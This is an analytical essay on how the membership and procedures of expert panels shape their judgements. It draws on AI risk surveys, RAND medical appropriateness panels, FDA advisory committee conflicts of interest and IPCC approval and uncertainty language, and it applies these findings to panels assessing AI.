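In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had just served on the first AI100 panel, surveyed AAAI fellows because he thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. He asked the fellows, who are chosen as distinguished researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, or 41% of those he asked. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

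Etzioni's article was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He concluded this by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They argued that people can expect a danger to be distant and still think it serious, as many do with climate change. They added that the same poll could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

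They were right that the poll measured only timing, but their own evidence was weaker than they implied. They cited Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 people responded, so that could mean as few as 15 people. In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom but conceded little else. He still maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data.

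### Changing ten seats on a panel of twenty

The tournament's figures allow a rough calculation of how much a panel's membership could affect its forecast. Suppose every AI specialist puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3% and every superforecaster puts it at 0.38%, the medians for their groups in the tournament. Suppose also that nobody changes their mind and that all answers count equally. The mean for a panel of 15 specialists and five superforecasters is then (15 × 3% + 5 × 0.38%) ÷ 20, or about 2.3%. With five specialists and 15 superforecasters, it is (5 × 3% + 15 × 0.38%) ÷ 20, or about 1.0%.

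| Pooled estimate of extinction by 2100 | 15 specialists, 5 superforecasters | 5 specialists, 15 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |

Changing ten seats more than halves the mean and cuts the median to about an eighth of its original value. The median moves further because it matches the majority's forecast, so here it would jump as soon as either group had 11 seats. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could therefore get much closer to it by choosing the members, and closer still by choosing the kind of average.

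The least realistic assumption is that everyone in a group agrees. If one specialist on the first panel thought the chance was 50% instead of 3%, the mean would rise from 2.3% to 4.7%, a bigger change than from switching the ten seats, while the median would stay the same. Real forecasts include such outliers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, converted them into annual risks and left out answers of exactly zero. The mean was about nine times the median. On a small panel, which specialists are included may matter more than how many there are.

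A written report need not match either average. Under a consensus rule, a few sceptics can block a strong statement, as may have happened in the European Commission's expert group. In the International AI Safety Report, the chair decides the wording. Words are also less precise than numbers, so the authors could describe both 2.3% and 1.0% as "unlikely but serious", or avoid an estimate altogether by writing that experts disagree.

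The two groups might also recommend similar priorities. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But they differed on how to spend $50 billion in a world with no existing programmes. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, while the specialists still chose AI.

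## What studies of medical and climate panels have measured

Nobody has tested the effect of membership by giving two AI panels the same task but different members. Researchers in medicine have come fairly close, because one common method of writing medical guidance has every panel member privately rate the same list of cases. Others have compared drug committee members' votes with their financial interests. Research on the IPCC is less direct, but it shows what happens to a panel's wording between the scientists and the reader.

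### How the RAND method works

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the appropriateness method in the 1980s. They wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients did not need, and how often patients went without ones they did. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the method combines the published evidence with the judgement of a panel. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

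1. Researchers review the literature and write a long list of "indications". Each one describes a type of patient by symptoms, medical history and test results.
2. Panel members rate the procedure for every indication, alone and at home. A 9 means that the expected benefits greatly outweigh the expected harms, and a 1 means the reverse. Members ignore cost.
3. The panel meets for a day or two. Members see their own ratings beside everyone else's and discuss the indications on which they differ. They may also rewrite the list.
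4. Members rate every indication again in private. The moderator does not push them towards consensus.

A median rating of 7 to 9 makes a procedure appropriate for that kind of patient, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. The procedure is uncertain if the median falls in between or the panel disagrees. Paul Shekelle, who led RAND's research on back pain, explained the test for disagreement in a talk that Dynamic Chiropractic printed as *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. The researchers drop the highest and lowest of nine ratings. The panel disagrees if the other seven include at least one in the top third of the scale and one in the bottom third.

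Suppose all surgeons would rate an operation 8 for a certain type of patient and all other doctors would rate it 3. A panel of nine surgeons would call the operation appropriate, a panel of nine other doctors would call it inappropriate, and any panel with at least two of each would call it uncertain. Under this rule, a mixed panel publicly records that the specialties disagree rather than producing a compromise between them. Consensus text usually hides such disagreement.

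### The same question for different specialties

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors. The other had three chiropractors, two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family doctor trained in manipulation. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate an indication appropriate, but both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate.

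The mixed panel found manipulation appropriate for 7% of its 1,550 indications, inappropriate for 60% and uncertain for 33%. These are percentages of the listed indications, not of the patients chiropractors see. Many of the inappropriate indications covered rare or dangerous conditions, such as tumours and unhealed fractures.

The comparison is close to the ideal test, but RAND ran the panels in 1990 and 1991, and their lists of indications differed slightly. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports that the chiropractors rated 1,570 indications. There was also only one panel of each kind, and two panels of chiropractors might have disagreed with each other too.

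Other researchers have compared specialties within a panel, where everyone has read the same review and heard the same discussion. *Variations by Specialty in Physician Ratings of the Appropriateness and Necessity of Indications for Procedures* (Kahan and colleagues, 1996) found that doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it more highly than doctors who did not. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) gives the size of the gap for one operation, the repair of a swollen abdominal artery. Three vascular surgeons on a RAND panel gave it an average rating of 5.1 across 782 indications, and the other six doctors gave it 4.5. The averages were 6.8 and 5.8 on whether the operation was necessary, a stricter question that covered 221 indications.

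These gaps are modest on a nine-point scale. The panel's average for appropriateness was about 4.7, so replacing the six other doctors with surgeons who rated like the first three would have raised it by only 0.4. But a small shift can move individual indications across a boundary. Herrin and colleagues concluded that the split within the panel explained why its ratings differed so much from the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' professional societies.

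*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared groups. People who performed a procedure tended to consider it more appropriate than people who did not. People whose work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others. The reviewers found no clear pattern by country and, apart from specialty, little general evidence that members' characteristics mattered.

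### Two experiments in Britain

Many of the earlier studies treated all of a panel's ratings as independent. Nine people who rate 1,550 indications produce 13,950 ratings, but one enthusiast among them can raise hundreds of those ratings. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, point out that researchers who assume independence will usually be too confident in their results.

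They allowed for this in a larger experiment, with 346 participants in 20 groups. Some groups had only general practitioners (GPs), while others also had mental health professionals. All of them rated four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Profession made the largest difference, ahead of age and sex. The model gives these gaps in the first ratings for chronic fatigue:

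| Treatment | GPs' ratings compared with mental health professionals' |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.2 points lower |
| Behavioural therapy | 0.6 points lower |
| Antidepressants | 0.3 points higher |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | 0.3 points higher |

Most of these results fit the rule that people favour what they do, since GPs prescribe antidepressants and therapists provide therapy. The last row does not fit, because GPs do not usually provide psychodynamic therapy. This may be because many of the mental health professionals were recruited from an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists, who could be expected to prefer their own school to a rival one. Counting panellists by profession would not have revealed this, just as counting computer scientists does not reveal their specialties.

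Discussion narrowed the differences between members' ratings but did not remove them. For each point by which a member's first rating differed from the group's median, the second rating moved about 0.3 points towards the median. After allowing for this, mental health professionals' ratings still shifted slightly more in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs' ratings did.

Unlike most studies of panels, the experiment also compared the groups' ratings with published research. The meeting groups' ratings agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when the group had a literature review, when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed, and when all the members were GPs. Hutchings and Raine recommend mixed groups because they can take account of more opinions. That is a good reason to mix a panel, but the English experiment suggests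 that a wider range of opinion does not guarantee a more accurate answer.

Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999) came closest to randomising whom a panel member hears from, in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*. They asked family doctors and health service managers by post to rate 240 possible measures of primary care quality. After one round, they randomly chose who would see the ratings of both professions and who would see only those of their own. Managers gave higher ratings than doctors overall, perhaps because the measures would be used to assess the doctors. Among people who saw both sets, ratings moved towards those of the other profession. Membership therefore affects a panel through both the opinions members bring and the opinions their colleagues hear.

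These findings do not show that doctors favour their own procedures for money, because people who believe in a treatment are more likely to learn it, and specialists see different patients. Shekelle noted that surgeons see only some of the people with heart disease, while internists and family doctors see many others. Employers may also influence doctors' views. In a survey of American doctors about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, those at hospitals that offered heart surgery rated angiography more highly for uncomplicated cases than those at other hospitals. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which both insure and treat patients, rated it lower than others did.

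### Money and votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, summarises research on 409 of these meetings between 2010 and 2021. The agency's decisions mostly matched the votes, particularly the favourable ones, but it consulted its committees less often over time. Members declare their financial ties and vote by name, so researchers can compare their ties with their votes.

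In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get fuller disclosure. At least one voting participant had declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but recusals were rare. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous.

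The researchers found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts of interest and how a committee voted. They then compared members within the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. In this comparison, a figure above 1 means that members with a conflict were more likely to support the drug.

| Member's financial tie | Meetings | Relative likelihood of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
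|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39–1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12–1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.17 |

The pattern is odd, because a competitor's consultant has no obvious reason to help the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that ties to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The FDA may also have screened out the people with the largest stakes in the maker. The figure for makers is based on only 11 meetings, so it is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

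Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would not have reversed any result. It would have made the vote margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote shrinks its margin.

But averages can hide exceptional cases. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which fell outside the study period, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

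Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no financial ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds.

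These odds ratios imply that if an unconflicted member had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with an exclusive tie would have a 60% chance and a member of the maker's advisory board would have an 83% chance. Serving on the board may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies probably invite experts who already like their products.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) are more sceptical about the effect of money. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval. With a broader definition, the relationship reversed. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did. They also found that after an act of Congress in effect excluded conflicted members, average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose.

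A wider review, *Conflicts of interest* by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, still found an association when it pooled studies of clinical guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Favourable recommendations were about 26% more common when authors had financial conflicts, though the reviewers stressed that other differences between the documents might explain some of this. They found only one study of authors' medical specialty as an interest that might affect recommendations. In that study, guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening, but there were just 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for the ratio was 0.92 to 4.77.

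Researchers have studied financial conflicts much more than prior opinions, and officials have also been more concerned about them. Financial interests are easier to declare and count. When the FDA's commissioner asked for advice on committees, the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treated "intellectual bias" as a separate problem but gave financial conflicts more attention than any other subject.

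Financial ties are harder to count among people who seem to represent the public. Lurie and colleagues found that, in 32 of 44 statements declaring an organisational conflict, patient groups acknowledged funding from a company with a stake in the meeting. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the FDA still gives less attention to such ties among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among its scientists.

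### Who writes for the IPCC

Nobody can run an IPCC assessment twice with different authors, so researchers have mostly studied who the authors are and what they cite. The people who select authors must weigh expertise against region, gender and previous IPCC experience. They chose 721 experts for the sixth assessment and, in 2025, 664 from 111 countries for the seventh.

Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, sorted about 14,000 references in the IPCC's third assessment by field. Natural science dominated, especially the earth sciences, and economics dominated the social science references. The panel's authors could have preferred the fields they knew, those fields could have produced more climate research, or both, and the references alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

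In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced the training and co-authorships of the people who assessed ways to cut emissions for the fifth assessment. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and scholars from the humanities hardly took part. A few authors regularly wrote papers together. Many authors from different parts of the world had trained at American and British institutions, so the researchers doubted that recruiting from more regions would bring in as many new viewpoints as people hoped. The UN's AI panel may have the same problem.

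Both studies identify networks through which influence could travel, but neither shows that different authors would have reached different conclusions. This makes them weaker evidence than two sets of ratings for the same list of patients.

### Line-by-line approval

Government approval gives researchers a better comparison, because the authors and the evidence stay the same while the procedure changes. Delegates from the member governments meet the lead authors for several days to go through the Summary for Policymakers. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the new wording is still consistent with the chapters. Since approval requires consensus, one government can hold up a sentence until a smaller group finds wording that everyone accepts. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without approving each sentence.

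The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for the fifth assessment, described one such negotiation in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Governments approved his section of the summary only after the authors deleted almost three-quarters of its text, including nearly all of the explanations and examples. At the same session, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the chapters, so the summary differs from them here because of the approval procedure, not the panel's membership.

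In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared successive versions of the summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, so Stavins's experience was not typical in every respect. Delegates often want a term explained or a qualification added. Approval also gives governments a stake in the result, because they cannot easily dismiss a sentence they have approved, and some people want a climate-style panel for AI for this reason.

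### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they are more likely to understate an alarming change than to exaggerate it. They attributed this partly to professional values such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who raises a false alarm may lose more respect than one who is too cautious, so scientists drift towards milder statements without being told to.

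In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because it judged the research too weak to support a number. A reader who missed that qualification could have concluded that the worst case had improved. In 2013 the IPCC could include more of this effect, and the upper end of its projections rose to almost a metre.

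The example supports the claim that the published range was too reassuring, but it is less clear why. The authors followed a defensible rule about which evidence to include, and a bolder group using the same rule might have published the same range.

Some evidence suggests that climate scientists have also erred toward overstatement, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledged part of it. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2013 the IPCC reported that 111 of 114 model runs had shown more surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than occurred. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that researchers often presented a scenario of very high emissions as the likely future when it had become increasingly implausible.

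Broader checks of global temperature projections do not show a consistent error in either direction. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, examined 17 projections published since 1970. After adjusting for differences between expected and actual emissions and other influences on climate, they found 14 consistent with the warming that followed. The least-drama hypothesis seems strongest for poorly understood processes such as ice-sheet collapse, and weak as a general rule about what climate scientists write. Critics can also fairly object that hand-picked cases cannot establish how common a tendency is.

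### What readers make of "very likely"

The IPCC uses two kinds of calibrated language. Authors express confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, including these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
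| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The terms require authors to agree on a probability as well as a word, but readers do not necessarily understand them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. The volunteers typically placed "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even when they could consult the official definitions.

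Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their interpretations were closer to the official meaning, and speakers of different languages agreed more.

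Misreading these terms can lead readers to underestimate a well-established danger, if they take "very likely" to mean 70%, or to greatly overestimate a remote one, if they take "very unlikely" to mean 25%. Wording also directs attention. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, found that a term such as "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, whereas "a small probability" makes them think about it happening. A panel could accurately describe the same 3% chance of catastrophe either way.

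### How far the results apply to AI

The finding about specialties probably applies best to questions that resemble the ones doctors answered, such as whether a company should release a model with certain test results or whether a court should use a particular program. Developers correspond to the surgeons, and the finding suggests that they would favour release somewhat more often than other experts who had read the same evidence. The gap between AI researchers and the British public over AI's benefits is consistent with this, though the public had not read the same evidence.

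The medical result does not predict who will be more worried about catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists saw much more danger than superforecasters did, but many of those specialists spent their time studying existential risks. If people tend to rate their own work highly, developers may be too favourable to building AI, and safety researchers may overstate the need for safety research. If a panel's organiser grouped both as insiders, these two effects would cancel out and the organiser would miss them.

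Medical panels' answers can also be checked against evidence. A later trial can show that a treatment works, and in the English experiment ratings could be compared with existing research. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful. Discussion may still bring an AI panel's members closer to agreement, but nobody could tell whether it had made their forecasts more accurate.

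The drug committee results are harder to apply to AI panels because the conflicts of interest differ. The FDA's voting members mostly had consulting fees, investments or research contracts, and industry representatives had no vote. The UN's AI panel gives company employees full membership. An employee's tie is usually exclusive and worth far more than a consultant's fee, so Pham-Kanter's result gives more reason for concern about these members than about a professor with small grants from several rival companies, though it does not show how large the effect would be. An FDA vote also concerns one company's product, whereas a sentence about AI risk may help some developers and hurt others.

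An AI panel that excluded developers could lose more expertise than the FDA's committees did, since much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems exists only inside companies. Still, Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and the International AI Safety Report has also been produced without company writers.

AI panels could easily adopt calibrated language but would find it difficult to use well. Climate scientists can often derive a probability from observations and physical models. An AI panel could do something similar for test scores or the length of tasks that agents complete, where past trends exist and forecasts can be checked within a year or two. For loss of control, a word such as "unlikely" would mostly summarise opinions, which varied enormously among the tournament's AI specialists. Readers would learn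 more from the published range of opinion than from a single term.

AI100's second panel and both groups in the tournament clearly erred on the side of least drama when predicting what AI would soon be able to do. This doesn't settle whether assessors have also understated the dangers, since a system can become capable faster than expected without becoming harder to control.

AI100 or the UN panel could run the missing experiment at modest cost. The organisers would recruit at least two panels made up mainly of developers and at least two made up mainly of outsiders, and give them all the same evidence review and the same list of perhaps a hundred specific statements. Members would rate each statement alone, discuss it and rate it again, as RAND's doctors did. Using several panels of each kind would show whether developer and outsider panels differ more than two panels of the same kind ordinarily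 do. If each panel then wrote a summary from its own ratings, readers could also see how much disagreement the summary left out.
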